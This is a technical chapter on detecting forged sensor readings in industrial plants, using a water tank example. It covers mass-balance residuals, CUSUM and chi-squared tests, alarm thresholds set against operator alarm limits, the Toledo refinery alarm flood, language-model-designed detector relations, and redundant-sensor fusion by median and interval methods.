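Any model fitted to operating records can reflect the old controller's behavior as well as the physics. If a PID controller always opened the inlet valve when the level fell, a model fitted to those records may predict high inflow whenever the level is low. A check based on that model will raise false alarms once a learned policy runs the valve differently. The engineer should derive the model's structure from physics, fit only the constants, and check the fit again after every policy update.

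### The mass balance of the example tank

In the 10-square-metre example tank, 1 percent of the normal flow is 0.0002 cubic metres per second. If each flow meter's error has this standard deviation, and the two errors are independent and constant over time, the error in the net flow has a standard deviation of 0.0002 × √2, or 0.00028 cubic metres per second. An error of that size adds up to 0.12 cubic metres of water over 7 minutes, or 12 millimetres of level. Over a day it adds up to 24 cubic metres, or 2.4 metres of level, which makes the calculated level useless.

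The two level readings at the ends of the window add noise of about 7 millimetres, however long the window is. For a window of *T* seconds, the total uncertainty in millimetres is therefore

$$\sigma(T) = \sqrt{7.1^2 + (0.028\,T)^2}$$

Level noise is the main source of error in short windows and flow error is the main source in long ones, with the two equal at about 4 minutes. The gradual attack's change of 5 millimetres per reading amounts to 0.7 standard deviations over 10 seconds, 4 over one minute and 15 over 7 minutes. A window much longer than 7 minutes would gain little, because the change can never exceed 18 standard deviations and the tank overflows in just under 12 minutes.

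The same formula gives the slowest forgery that the balance can detect. Flow error accumulates at about 0.1 metres per hour, so an attacker who lowers the level reading by less than 0.3 metres per hour stays within three standard deviations in a window of any length. After just over an hour, the forgery is large enough to overflow the tank. Calibration helps, because a day of normal operation reveals the average error of the two meters to within millimetres of level. If calibration removes nine tenths of the error, an undetected attack needs about ten hours to overflow the tank. But if software recalibrates the offset continuously, the attacker can get around this, because the software will gradually correct for the forgery as if it were meter bias.

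The starting level of each prediction matters as much as the window. Let $b_k$ be the amount by which the reported level is too low at step *k*. If the model starts from the last reported level, that level already contains $b_k$, so the next residual is

$$r_{k+1} = -(b_{k+1} - b_k) + \text{noise}$$

When the model starts each prediction from the last reported level, only the latest increase in the forgery appears in the residual, because the earlier false readings also lower the prediction. Urbina and colleagues overflowed a tank in SWaT this way without raising an alarm in a test that judged each residual separately. If the model instead starts from a level recorded before the attack and adds up the flows from there, the residual contains all of $-b_k$, along with all the flow error since that level was recorded.

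A 7-minute window is a compromise, and it captures only the error added in the last 7 minutes. If an attacker stops increasing the error, the residual disappears within 7 minutes, even though the reported level is still wrong. In their experiments, Mu and colleagues always restarted the hydraulic model from tank levels reported before the attack began, which they could do because they had scheduled it. Operators of a real plant don't know when an attack began, but they can restart the long calculation from a level that the attacker cannot easily change, such as a manual measurement or the level at which a separately wired float switch trips.

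### Finding the readings that no relation covers

A coverage table has a row for each reading and a column for each relation. Entering the smallest error in the reading that the relation would reveal is more useful than ticking the cell, because a reading can appear in a relation without affecting it noticeably. If residual *j* changes by $J_{ji}$ per unit change in reading *i*, and its threshold is $\tau_j$, that error is $\tau_j/|J_{ji}|$.

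The table below does this for the example tank, with thresholds at three standard deviations. It assumes a curve of inflow against valve position that is accurate to 3 percent, and it adds an outlet chlorine sensor, which the policy uses for dosing. Percentages are of the normal flow.

| Reading | Mass balance over 10 seconds | Mass balance over 7 minutes | Valve curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 21 mm | 41 mm | none |
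| Inflow | 106% | 5% | 10% |
| Outflow | 106% | 5% | none |
| Valve position | none | none | 10% |
| Chlorine | none | none | none |

Over 10 seconds, the mass balance includes both flow meters but reveals only errors larger than the entire normal flow. The chlorine row is empty, so an attacker can report any plausible chlorine value. If the plant meters the chlorine it adds, the row can be filled by dividing the dose by the water flow to get an expected concentration to compare with the reading. Otherwise, the plant needs another sensor.

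The engineer can then multiply each entry by the policy's gradient for that reading. With the linear valve policy considered earlier, the 41 millimetres of level error that the 7-minute balance may miss correspond to about 20 percent of normal flow. The next relation or sensor should check the readings with the largest products.

Recorded attacks provide a second test. Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack on SWaT as covered if more than 1 percent of the data recorded during it broke a relation. Five relations covered 12 of 35 attacks, and nine covered 20. They also cite an earlier audit of SWaT in which relations found by software detected 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Many of the missed attacks targeted stages without meters or changed the plant by no more than its normal noise. Using more relations also causes more false alarms. With nine, up to 0.51 percent of normal data points broke at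 least one relation, or about 88 a day at one data point every 5 seconds.

Some plants have few relations to check. In data from WADI, a water distribution testbed, the same software found only seven links between pumps or valves and flows, and no usable mass balance. In data from HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found only three weak balances, and the check accepted all the fabricated data.

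### Relations written by a language model

Writing relations by hand for a whole plant is slow, expert work. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave the job to a language model. The model receives a short description of the plant, including its layout, tank dimensions and switching rules, and a record of normal operation. It never sees an attack. It proposes relations in a small formula language, each in the form

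$$r_t = g(x_{\le t}) - \theta^T \begin{bmatrix} h(x_{\le t}) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The language model chooses the quantity *g* to predict and the quantities *h* to predict it from. For example, it might choose to predict a tank's level change from the flows of the pumps that feed it. Ordinary least squares then finds the constants θ, so the language model doesn't need values for pipe friction or pump strength.

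The language model can test the relations it proposes with four tools. The first summarizes each signal, and the second computes correlations. The third fits a relation on one part of the normal data and tests it on another. It reports false alarms, signs of drift, and how often the relation reacts when a signal is shifted by half its standard deviation. The fourth combines all the relations and lists which ones cause false alarms and which signals no relation covers, which automates much of the coverage table. The finished detector runs without the language model. It averages each residual over a short window, scales it so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the largest scaled value exceeds a threshold set from normal data.

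The test was BATADAL, a public benchmark of attacks on a simulated town water network with hourly data from 43 signals. Most of its attacks hide their effects by replaying or shifting readings. The table gives results for the seven attacks in the test period. Recall is the share of attack hours with an alarm, precision is the share of alarm hours that fall within an attack, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, was the best of six baselines.

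| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 |
| PIA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| PIA with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 |

The gain came from concealed attacks. In four of them, PIA with Opus kept its alarm on for 82 to 99 percent of the attack, while no baseline did so for more than 36 percent. In one, the attacker replayed old pressure readings at a pumping station, which did not match the live readings at the neighbouring station on the same pipe. The baselines learn the plant's overall variation, which comes mostly from daily demand and pump switching. A moderate false shift is small compared with that variation, but large compared with the normal disagreement between two pressures on one pipe.

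A design session with Opus took an average of 194 seconds and 52 tool calls, and produced about 20 formulas that an engineer can read. Data mattered more than the plant description. Without the tools, F1 fell by 0.28 for Opus and 0.22 for Sonnet. With the tools but only one sentence about the plant and anonymous signal names, F1 was 0.858 for Opus and 0.842 for Sonnet. Sonnet did better without the full description than with it. For Opus, the description helped mainly in locating attacks. The relation that triggered the alarm involved the attacked component every time with the description, and 71 percent of the time without it.

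All the detectors mostly missed one attack, in which the attacker altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller while the level in the plant's records stayed within its normal range. PIA with Opus had an alarm on for 19 percent of the attack. This attack matters most for a learned controller, and better formulas won't detect it if the altered reading never enters the records used to compute the relations.

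BATADAL's data come from a simulator, so they fit the physical equations more exactly than data from a real plant with ageing pumps and unrecorded repairs would. The benchmark has also been public since 2018, so the language models may have seen descriptions of it in training, although this is less likely to explain their good results because they also did well with anonymous signals. Even so, the design takes only three minutes, so the method is easy to try on any plant with clean records. An attacker who has those records can also use it.

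*SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recovers a different kind of relation, the formula an industrial controller uses to turn its inputs into commands. The controller's code is often confidential, so the program generates candidate formulas, compares their outputs with recorded commands, and favours short formulas that fit. On SWaT, it found 15 rules in about four hours and reached an F1 of 0.833, against 0.760 for the best baseline.

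That score is not comparable with PIA's because the plants differ and Zhou and colleagues report the best F1 over all thresholds. Finding that threshold requires knowing when the attacks happened, whereas PIA's threshold was set from normal data alone. SRLR also addresses a different threat from PIA. It is designed to detect altered controllers and assumes that sensor readings are accurate. Of the 36 attacks on SWaT, 11 changed sensor values that the recovered rules did not constrain, so the program could only check whether those values stayed within their past range. The owner of a learned policy can check its outputs against a copy of the network, so SRLR is most useful for the fixed-rule controllers elsewhere in the plant. A false level reading that misleads the policy may still be inconsistent with those controllers' actions.

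### Signs of a poor relation

When a relation no longer fits, its residuals show a pattern that often points to the cause. A slow trend suggests sensor drift. Readings from SWaT's chemical analysers shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack records as reagents ran out and probes fouled, so Nijsse and colleagues excluded those instruments from their relations. Excluding them limits false alarms but leaves their readings unchecked, which is serious if a policy uses those readings to dose chemicals.

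Alarms that return every summer or every Monday morning usually mean that the records of normal operation were too short to include those conditions. Mu and colleagues' hydraulic model assumed normal water consumption, so a legitimate rise in demand could make tank levels, pressures and pump flows all depart from its predictions at once. Meters compared directly with each other still agreed then, which is a good reason to include relations that don't depend on assumed demand.

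Unmeasured flows affect the residual differently. In the example tank, a leak of 0.0005 cubic metres per second makes the level fall 21 millimetres further than predicted every 7 minutes, whatever the flow. An inflow meter that reads 2.5 percent too high has the same effect at normal flow, but twice the effect when the flow doubles. Plotting the residual against flow can therefore distinguish a leak from this meter error, and plotting it against rainfall can reveal unmetered water entering an open tank.

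A sudden, lasting change in the residual after maintenance suggests new equipment or a new setting, while brief spikes when valves move suggest a timing mismatch. Zhou and colleagues saw false alarms when a valve or its flow meter updated late, even though the recovered rule was correct. Wear is harder to recognize because a worn pump no longer follows its original curve. When Mu and colleagues treated any departure from the pump curve as proof of an attack, their program classified every case of pump wear as an attack.

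Refitting removes all these patterns, and it can also remove the traces of a slow attack. Before refitting, someone should confirm the cause independently, for instance with a portable flow meter or a pump test. The old relation should keep running alongside the new one for a while so the engineer can see whether the confirmed cause explains the whole difference.

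## Choosing a test and an alarm threshold operators can handle

A residual is almost never exactly zero, even when every reading is true, so the engineer needs a rule for when to alert an operator. A low threshold catches small forgeries but raises many false alarms, and operators who get too many of these stop responding to them. The choice of test also matters, because some tests detect a small, lasting error far sooner than others at the same false alarm rate.

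### Tests on the latest residuals

The simplest test sets a limit on a single residual and raises an alarm when

$$|r_k| > \tau$$

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and τ is 3σ, one check in 370 raises a false alarm. This test catches a large, sudden error at once but is slow to find small ones. If an attacker shifts the residual by 1σ and keeps it there, the residual crosses τ only once in 44 readings on average.

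The chi-squared test combines *p* residuals into one number. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, define it as

$$z_k = r_k^T\,\Sigma^{-1} r_k, \qquad \text{alarm if } z_k > \alpha$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the residuals in normal operation, which describes how noisy each one is and how closely they move together. If the noise is Gaussian, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. The threshold is then $\alpha = 2P^{-1}(1-A,\,p/2)$, where *A* is the chosen false-alarm probability and $P^{-1}$ is the inverse of the regularized lower incomplete gamma function, which statistics packages provide. For two residuals the formula reduces to $\alpha = -2\ln A$, so a false-alarm rate of one in 370 checks requires a threshold of 11.8.

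This test is useful because it weights the residuals by Σ. Suppose two level gauges on one tank have residuals with a correlation of 0.9 because both predictions rely on the same flow meters. If both residuals are 2σ too high, *z* is only 4.2, since a flow error often moves them together. If one is 2σ too high and the other 2σ too low, *z* is 80, although neither residual would cross a 3σ limit on its own. Like the limit on a single residual, the chi-squared test uses only the residuals from the current step, so it doesn't accumulate evidence of a small error that keeps returning.

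### Tests that accumulate residuals

A moving average over the last *N* residuals reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from σ to σ/√*N*. With *N* = 16, a limit of three standard deviations falls from 3σ to 0.75σ. A steady shift of 1σ typically crosses this limit after 12 readings, while a single false reading has to be off by 12σ to cross it. An exponentially weighted moving average, $w_k = \lambda r_k + (1-\lambda)w_{k-1}$, behaves similarly but lets old residuals fade gradually. The example tank's 7-minute mass balance is already a moving sum of 42 ten-second residuals.

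A fixed window suits one size of error best. CUSUM, the cumulative sum, avoids choosing a window. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use this version:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_k > \tau$$

CUSUM subtracts a constant allowance, δ, at every step, so the sum stays low under ordinary noise and builds up only when residuals stay large. The allowance must exceed the normal average of $|r_k|$, which is 0.8σ for Gaussian noise, or the sum would reach the threshold even without an attack.

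Taking the absolute value wastes information, because a steady shift of 1σ raises the average of $|r_k|$ only from 0.80σ to 1.17σ. Keeping the sign and running two sums, one adding $r_k - \delta$ and the other $-r_k - \delta$, is usually better. Engineers then commonly set δ to half the shift they most want to catch. The table compares this two-sided CUSUM with a 3σ limit on single residuals. With δ at 0.5σ and a threshold of 4.77σ, the CUSUM gives one false alarm in about 370 readings, the same rate as the 3σ limit. The delays in the table assume independent Gaussian noise and a shift that stays in the residual.

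| Lasting shift in the residual | Average readings until an alarm, single limit | Average readings until an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 155 | 35 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6 | 4 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than a stateless test, which checks each residual alone, but it is slightly slower for large ones. It therefore makes sense to run both, with a high limit on the stateless test to catch jumps. Urbina and colleagues found that most earlier work on physics-based detection used only stateless tests. In one of their attacks on SWaT's acid dosing, the pump ignored commands to switch off while reporting that it was off. With a stateless and a stateful test both set to a false-alarm probability of 0.01, only the stateful test raised an alarm. A cruder attack, which faked a high pH reading, set off both.

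In the example tank, flow-meter error adds about 0.3 millimetres to the residual at every reading, always in the same direction, so an allowance of 1 millimetre covers three standard deviations of this error. The gradual attack lowers each level reading by a further 5 millimetres, so the sum grows by 4 millimetres per reading. With a threshold of 35 millimetres, five times the noise of one residual, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 90 seconds, ten minutes before the tank overflows. But an attacker who lowers the reading by less than 1 millimetre every 10 seconds, or 0.36 metres per hour, never makes the sum grow. A smaller allowance would catch this attack, but ordinary flow-meter error could then build up to an alarm too.

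After an alarm, the test resets the sum to zero. Without the reset, a single reading of 100σ would leave the sum so high that, falling by 0.5σ per reading, it would take half an hour to drop below the threshold. But during a lasting attack, the reset also silences the alarm while the sum builds up again. Operators could mistake this silence for recovery, so the display should keep showing the alarm until someone has checked the cause.

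### False alarms on the example tank

With a reading every 10 seconds, each relation is checked 8,640 times a day. Gaussian noise exceeds three standard deviations with a probability of 0.0027, so a limit at that level raises about 23 false alarms a day for one relation. Fifty such relations, a modest number for a whole plant, raise about 1,170. At five standard deviations, the probability falls to 0.00000057, and all fifty together raise one false alarm about every four days. However, the higher limit also increases the smallest level error that the tank's 7-minute balance can reliably detect, from 41 to 69 millimetres.

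That calculation depends on the tails of the noise distribution, where real sensor noise differs most from a Gaussian. Air bubbles, waves, late data packets and moving valves all produce occasional large residuals. Suppose the noise in one reading in a thousand has five times the usual standard deviation. Of the 432 such readings a day across fifty relations, about a third exceed the 5σ limit. The plant then gets 137 false alarms a day instead of one every four days.

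If the noise instead follows Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for noise with occasional large errors, it exceeds 5σ once in 750 checks at the same standard deviation, or about 570 times a day for the fifty relations. To return to one false alarm every four days, the engineer would have to raise the limit to about 25σ. That limit would miss a sudden error of 17 centimetres on the tank's 10-second balance.

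The engineer should therefore choose the threshold from recorded residuals, by counting how often each candidate value would have raised an alarm. The records have to be long, because if a relation raises no false alarms in *T* days, the engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 3/*T* per day. Showing that a relation raises fewer than one false alarm a month takes about 90 days of records with no false alarms.

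### Time between false alarms, and how rare attacks are

Researchers often report false alarms as a percentage, which says little until the reader knows how often the detector makes a decision. A rate of 0.1 percent means nearly nine false alarms a day with a check every 10 seconds, but one in six weeks with a check every hour. A CUSUM makes matters worse because it has no fixed decision period and may wait for more readings before raising an alarm. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend the average time between false alarms:

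$$E[T_{fa}] \approx \frac{T_E}{n_{FA}}$$

Here $T_E$ is the length of a period without attacks and $n_{FA}$ is the number of alarms in it. For CUSUM, the engineer has to rerun the calculation for each candidate threshold, because every alarm resets the sum and changes its later values. For one SWaT tank, Urbina and colleagues considered an average of 170 minutes between false alarms tolerable, which is more than eight a day. They estimated this average from 8 hours of normal operation, enough time for about three false alarms, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from one to thirteen hours.

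Whether an alarm deserves belief also depends on how often attacks happen. If a plant suffers one attack in ten years and the detector raises one false alarm a day, operators see 3,650 false alarms for each real one. Even if the detector catches every attack, the chance that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3650} \approx 0.03\%$$

This is the base-rate problem. Better attack detection cannot solve it, because the detector already catches the only attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the plant could have only one false alarm every ten years.

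Detecting equipment faults as well as attacks raises the share of alarms worth acting on. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* reports that intermittent failures in SWaT's motorized valves set off the detector, and does not count these as false alarms. Suppose the relations also reveal one real fault a month. Then 121 of every 3,771 alarms, or about 3 percent, are worth acting on. If the engineer cuts false alarms to one a month, that share rises to about half. A plant can justify such a detector more easily as a maintenance tool that also catches attacks than as a pure attack detector.

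### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial plant owners, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. VanCamp reports in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that all three set 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. A table in Emerson's reprint of the article gives this limit as 288 alarms a day and calls for action above 432 a day. It also states that no more than 1 percent of 10-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. A paper from the equipment maker ABB reports that EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one alarm in 10 minutes during steady running and fewer than ten in the first 10 minutes after a major upset.

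These numbers come mostly from the experience of companies on the committees, and VanCamp, a member of the ISA committee, wrote that the numbers need more research on human performance. EEMUA has since issued a new edition of *Alarm Systems* (2024) and the IEC a new edition of its standard (2022), so a plant should take its targets from the current texts.

The limits apply to all alarms on an operator's screen, and many plants exceeded them before adding attack detection. The table compares the calculated false alarms with industry averages from the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011).

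| Alarms | Per day |
|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 |
| Long-term maximum (VanCamp) | 288 |
| Average in oil and gas (Energy Institute) | 1,200 |
| Average in petrochemicals (Energy Institute) | 1,500 |
| Average in power (Energy Institute) | 2,000 |
| Fifty relations at 3σ, false alarms only | 1,170 |

Fifty relations checked at a 3σ threshold would average eight false alarms every 10 minutes, four times the long-term maximum. By chance alone, about a fifth of 10-minute periods would have more than ten.

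Most of the evidence that overload makes people miss important alarms comes from accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated a 2022 fire at BP's Toledo refinery in Ohio that killed two workers. The control console had recorded 3,712 alarms in the preceding 12 hours. When a drum that should have held mainly gas began filling with liquid, its high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. An operator radioed colleagues outside at 6:17, after 55 alarms in seven minutes. In the original attack on the example tank, a response that slow would have come after the tank overflowed.

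One alarm at Toledo pointed towards the source of the liquid. It sounded 22 times in the worst minute, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Operators had also shelved (temporarily silenced) two high-level alarms on the tower that was overflowing into the drum. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

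Monthly averages hide such floods. The Toledo console averaged fewer than 5 alarms an hour in January 2022 and 9.5 on the day before the fire, both within the long-term maximum. On the day of the fire it averaged 254.5. One percent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the 1 percent target while one shift is overwhelmed for most of its hours. CSB asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes ISA-18.2, to add targets for single floods. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that the society had agreed and sent a timetable by May 2025.

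Physical checks are likely to make an alarm flood worse. An upset takes the plant outside the conditions in which the engineer fitted the relations, so many residuals grow just as the ordinary alarms arrive. An attacker could wait for an upset. The engineer should therefore replay recorded start-ups, trips and upsets through the detector and measure its alarm count in the worst 10 minutes as well as its daily average.

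### False alarms from attack detectors in real plants

Little has been published on how attack detectors behave in daily operation. The people running the relation-based detector at SWaT reported no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 hackfest. That is encouraging, but SWaT was then a two-year-old research plant, and the detector's designers were watching it. They cautioned that such a detector could still raise false alarms, though probably few if its relations were complete, correct and well tuned. By contrast, normal SWaT data violated Nijsse and colleagues' nine relations up to 88 times a day.

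In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) applied the same designed disturbances to a simulator and to data from a real plant. Each detector was limited to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, classical statistical detectors found six of seven disturbances every time. Detection fell on the real plant, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator still tended to rank high on the plant, but how often a detector fired on the simulator did not predict how often it fired on the plant. An engineer can therefore use a simulator to choose between tests, but has to set the thresholds on the plant's own data.

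Too few alarms can also be a warning. Hashemi and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps every residual just below the threshold also removes the normal false alarms, and an operator might notice their absence. If a relation normally raises 23 false alarms a day, the chance of two hours without one is about 15 percent, and a whole day without one practically never happens by chance. Software can watch for such gaps without interrupting operators, but an informed attacker can defeat it by causing alarms at the normal rate.

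### Reducing the load without raising every threshold

According to the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. "Residual 14 high" fails this test, but "Tank 3 level reading disagrees with flows; read the sight glass" passes if someone can reach the tank before it overflows. If nobody can, the plant needs an automatic response.

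#### Combining relations

A single chi-squared test on all fifty residuals, with a threshold of 82, raises 23 false alarms a day instead of 1,170. If an error spreads over many sensors and shifts every residual by 0.8σ, the test detects it about half the time at each reading. An error in just one residual has to reach about 5.8σ to be detected as often, because the noise in the other 49 obscures it. Fifty separate limits of 4σ raise about the same number of false alarms and catch the single error sooner, but they detect the spread-out error only about 3 percent of the time. Operators worried about both kinds of error can use the chi-squared test and the separate limits together, splitting the permitted false alarms between them.

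Requiring two relations to agree is more effective. If two independent relations each raise one false alarm a day, their false alarms will fall within a minute of each other about once every two years. If one attack in ten years breaks both relations, about one in six joint alarms is real, compared with one in several thousand alarms from a single relation.

This rule misses many false readings because they break only one relation. In the example tank, only the mass balance checks the level, so a rule that requires two broken relations would never raise an alarm for a false level. Relations that share a sensor also tend to fail together. The mass balance and the valve curve both use the inflow meter, so one glitch in that meter can trigger an alarm despite the rule. It is therefore better to use agreement between relations to rank alarms than to decide whether to show them.

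Grouping is a gentler option that keeps every test running but shows the operator one message for alarms with a common cause. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, gives the example of a failed air compressor that sets off a dozen alarms on the valves it supplies. Once the operator knows about the compressor, the control system can suppress the rest. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites work in which fault trees cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80 percent. Suppression needs more caution where someone may be falsifying readings, because a faked compressor failure could hide a dozen true alarms. The software should let the operator view hidden alarms on request and check that the supposed cause would explain each one.

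#### Requiring persistence

For fifty relations with independent Gaussian noise, requiring two successive residuals beyond 3σ on the same side reduces false alarms from 1,170 a day to about 1.6. It also increases the average delay in detecting a lasting shift of 3σ from 20 seconds to one minute. Control systems offer a similar tool called an on-delay, which waits a set time before announcing an alarm. They also offer a deadband, which prevents an alarm from clearing and sounding again until the value has moved well back into the normal range. At Toledo, six alarms accounted for nearly half of all alarms in the last 75 minutes, and CSB concluded that better use of on-delays and deadbands would have made the alarm flood more manageable.

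A persistence rule helps less when the noise changes slowly, because one excursion lasts for several readings. It can also remove the only evidence of an attack. The original attack on the example tank produced only one large residual in the 10-second balance, and a rule requiring two in a row would have discarded it. The engineer should exempt very large residuals from the rule, or apply it to residuals from a prediction that starts from an older, trusted level.

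#### Thresholds for each operating mode

Suppose a mixer makes waves in a tank for one hour a day, raising the noise in a residual from 5 to 20 millimetres. An alarm limit of 15 millimetres, which suits the other 23 hours, would raise about 160 false alarms in that hour. Using a limit of 60 millimetres all day would avoid them, but an attacker could then hide errors four times as large the rest of the time. Setting the limit at 60 millimetres when the mixer is on and 15 when it is off solves both problems.

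Separate limits are less reliable just after each switch, when the plant is still settling and fits neither mode. Rare modes, such as an emergency shutdown, may also have too few records to set a limit. An attacker who can fake the signal that the mixer is running gets the wider limit, so the detector should confirm the mode from a separate measurement such as motor current. A learned policy that moves valves continuously may not have clear modes, in which case the threshold can vary smoothly with conditions. In the example tank, the flow-meter error doubles when the flow doubles, so the part of the threshold that covers this error should double too.

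#### Naming the suspect component

An alarm that names a component saves the operator a search. Formulas that an engineer can read, such as the control rules recovered by Zhou and colleagues or PIA's relations, help because the broken relation shows which readings disagree. Naming a component doesn't delay the test, but it may mislead the operator. In the triangle of power lines, one false meter produced the same residual on all three lines, so a program forced to name one of them would have been guessing. An operator sent to a healthy instrument loses time and may then trust the false one more. When several components fit the evidence equally well, the alarm should list them all.

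#### Sending alarms to the right person

Some alarms don't need an operator. CSB notes that ISA-18.2 suggests moving an alarm to another system if the operator's only task would be to pass it on. A slow drift in a flow balance can go onto a maintenance engineer's daily list, while a sudden disagreement about the level of a nearly full tank goes to the control room. The daily list adds a delay of up to a day, so the engineer has to work out how much harm the error could do in that time.

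Alarms could also go to a security team, though such teams already have too many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies on using AI to filter, rank, group and explain those alerts. Such software may also help sort the alarms that physical checks raise, but it adds a new way to miss an attack, because the AI can wrongly dismiss an alarm.

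#### Keeping exceptions temporary

Whatever the starting thresholds, someone will ask to raise one after a week of false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet (2026)* describes how exceptions added to silence false alarms build up and remain in public collections of security detection rules. The same could easily happen with physical checks, and an attacker could encourage it by causing harmless alarms until the staff widen a limit. At Toledo, the control system let operators shelve an alarm for at most 12 hours. Changes to a detector's thresholds should also expire, unless someone has found the cause of the alarms. Before a wider limit is approved, the engineer should recalculate the smallest error the detector would still catch and enter it in the coverage table, so that the approver can see which errors will go undetected.

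## Adding redundant and different kinds of sensors

A slow enough forgery of the example tank's level reading passes the mass-balance check at any threshold, because the false change stays within the flow meters' error. A second level gauge would expose it, because the two readings would drift apart however slowly the forged one moved.

Direct redundancy means several instruments that measure the same quantity, such as three level gauges on one tank. Calculated redundancy means obtaining the quantity from other readings. The mass balance gives the level from the flows, and a pressure sensor at the tank floor gives it from the weight of the water:

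$$h = \frac{p}{\rho g}$$

Here *p* is the pressure above atmospheric, ρ is the density of the liquid and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Each metre of water adds 9.8 kilopascals, so a sensor accurate to 0.05 kilopascals gives the level to about 5 millimetres. This level doesn't drift, whereas the level calculated from the flow meters is typically off by 10 centimetres after an hour. However, if the liquid is 2 percent less dense than assumed, the calculated level of a 5-metre column is 10 centimetres too low.

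### Voting, the median and overlapping intervals

Two-out-of-three voting suits sensors with only two states. If a tank has three float switches and the pump stops when at least two of them trip, a single faulty switch can neither prevent a needed stop nor cause a false one. For gauges that give a number, the equivalent is to use the median, or middle, of the three readings, because the median is above a limit exactly when at least two of the readings are.

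Suppose the water in the example tank is at its normal maximum, which counts as zero. Two uncompromised gauges read +4 and −3 millimetres, and an attacker chooses the third gauge's reading.

| Third gauge (mm) | Average (mm) | Median (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (honest) | +0.7 | +1 |
| −20 | −6 | −3 |
| −400 | −133 | −3 |
| −1,200 | −400 | −3 |

The forged gauge shifts the average by a third of its own error, however large that error is. An error of −1,200 millimetres lowers the average by 400 millimetres, which recreates the original attack that overflowed the tank. The forged gauge cannot pull the median below the lower of the two genuine readings. With 5 millimetres of noise, that reading is on average 2.8 millimetres below the true level, however large the forgery is and however long it lasts. Poor calibration lets the attacker shift the median further. If one unforged gauge always reads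 30 millimetres low, a forged reading below it keeps the median at that gauge's reading.

The median is slightly noisier than the average, at 3.3 millimetres against 2.9. If a learned policy receives all three readings separately and the simulated gauges differ only by random noise, training therefore favours something close to an average. A forged gauge then shifts the policy's estimate of the level by about a third of the gauge's error. An engineer can prevent this by giving the policy only the median. A Kalman filter with fixed weights has the same weakness as the average.

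*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a third method, in which each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value, rather than a single number. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least *n − f* of the ranges. The method therefore returns the smallest and largest values that lie in at least that many ranges, as the bounds on the true value. If no value lies in that many, more than *f* sensors are wrong and the software should raise an alarm.

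With a margin of 15 millimetres, the uncompromised gauges give ranges of −11 to +19 and −18 to +12. When the forged range is far away, the result is their overlap, −11 to +12. But if the attacker raises the forged range until its top just touches −18, that value lies in two ranges, and the lower end of the result jumps by 7 millimetres, from −11 to −18. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby used a theorem prover to confirm that the method's result always contains the correct value. Rushby generally prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. The variant takes the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end and the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end. In the example, it gives −18 to +12 for any forged range that lies entirely below −18.

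The variant is the better choice for a learned controller, because limiting the policy's gradient achieves little if the policy's input can jump. The policy can use the middle of the range, while overflow protection uses the top.

### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

Few plants have three gauges for every quantity. Readings of different quantities can still support each other through the plant's physics, and a theorem states how far this goes. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a linear plant:

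$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + e_t$$

The state *x* holds the levels, temperatures or other quantities that describe the plant, and *y* holds the readings. The attack *e* is zero for every uncompromised sensor and can be any size for the others. Adding known commands to the model doesn't change the result. A plant is observable if the readings over time uniquely determine its state.

The theorem says that an engineer can recover the true state with any *s* sensors false if and only if the plant stays observable after the removal of any 2*s* sensors. Fawzi and colleagues write the condition as

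$$|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,| > 2s \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0$$

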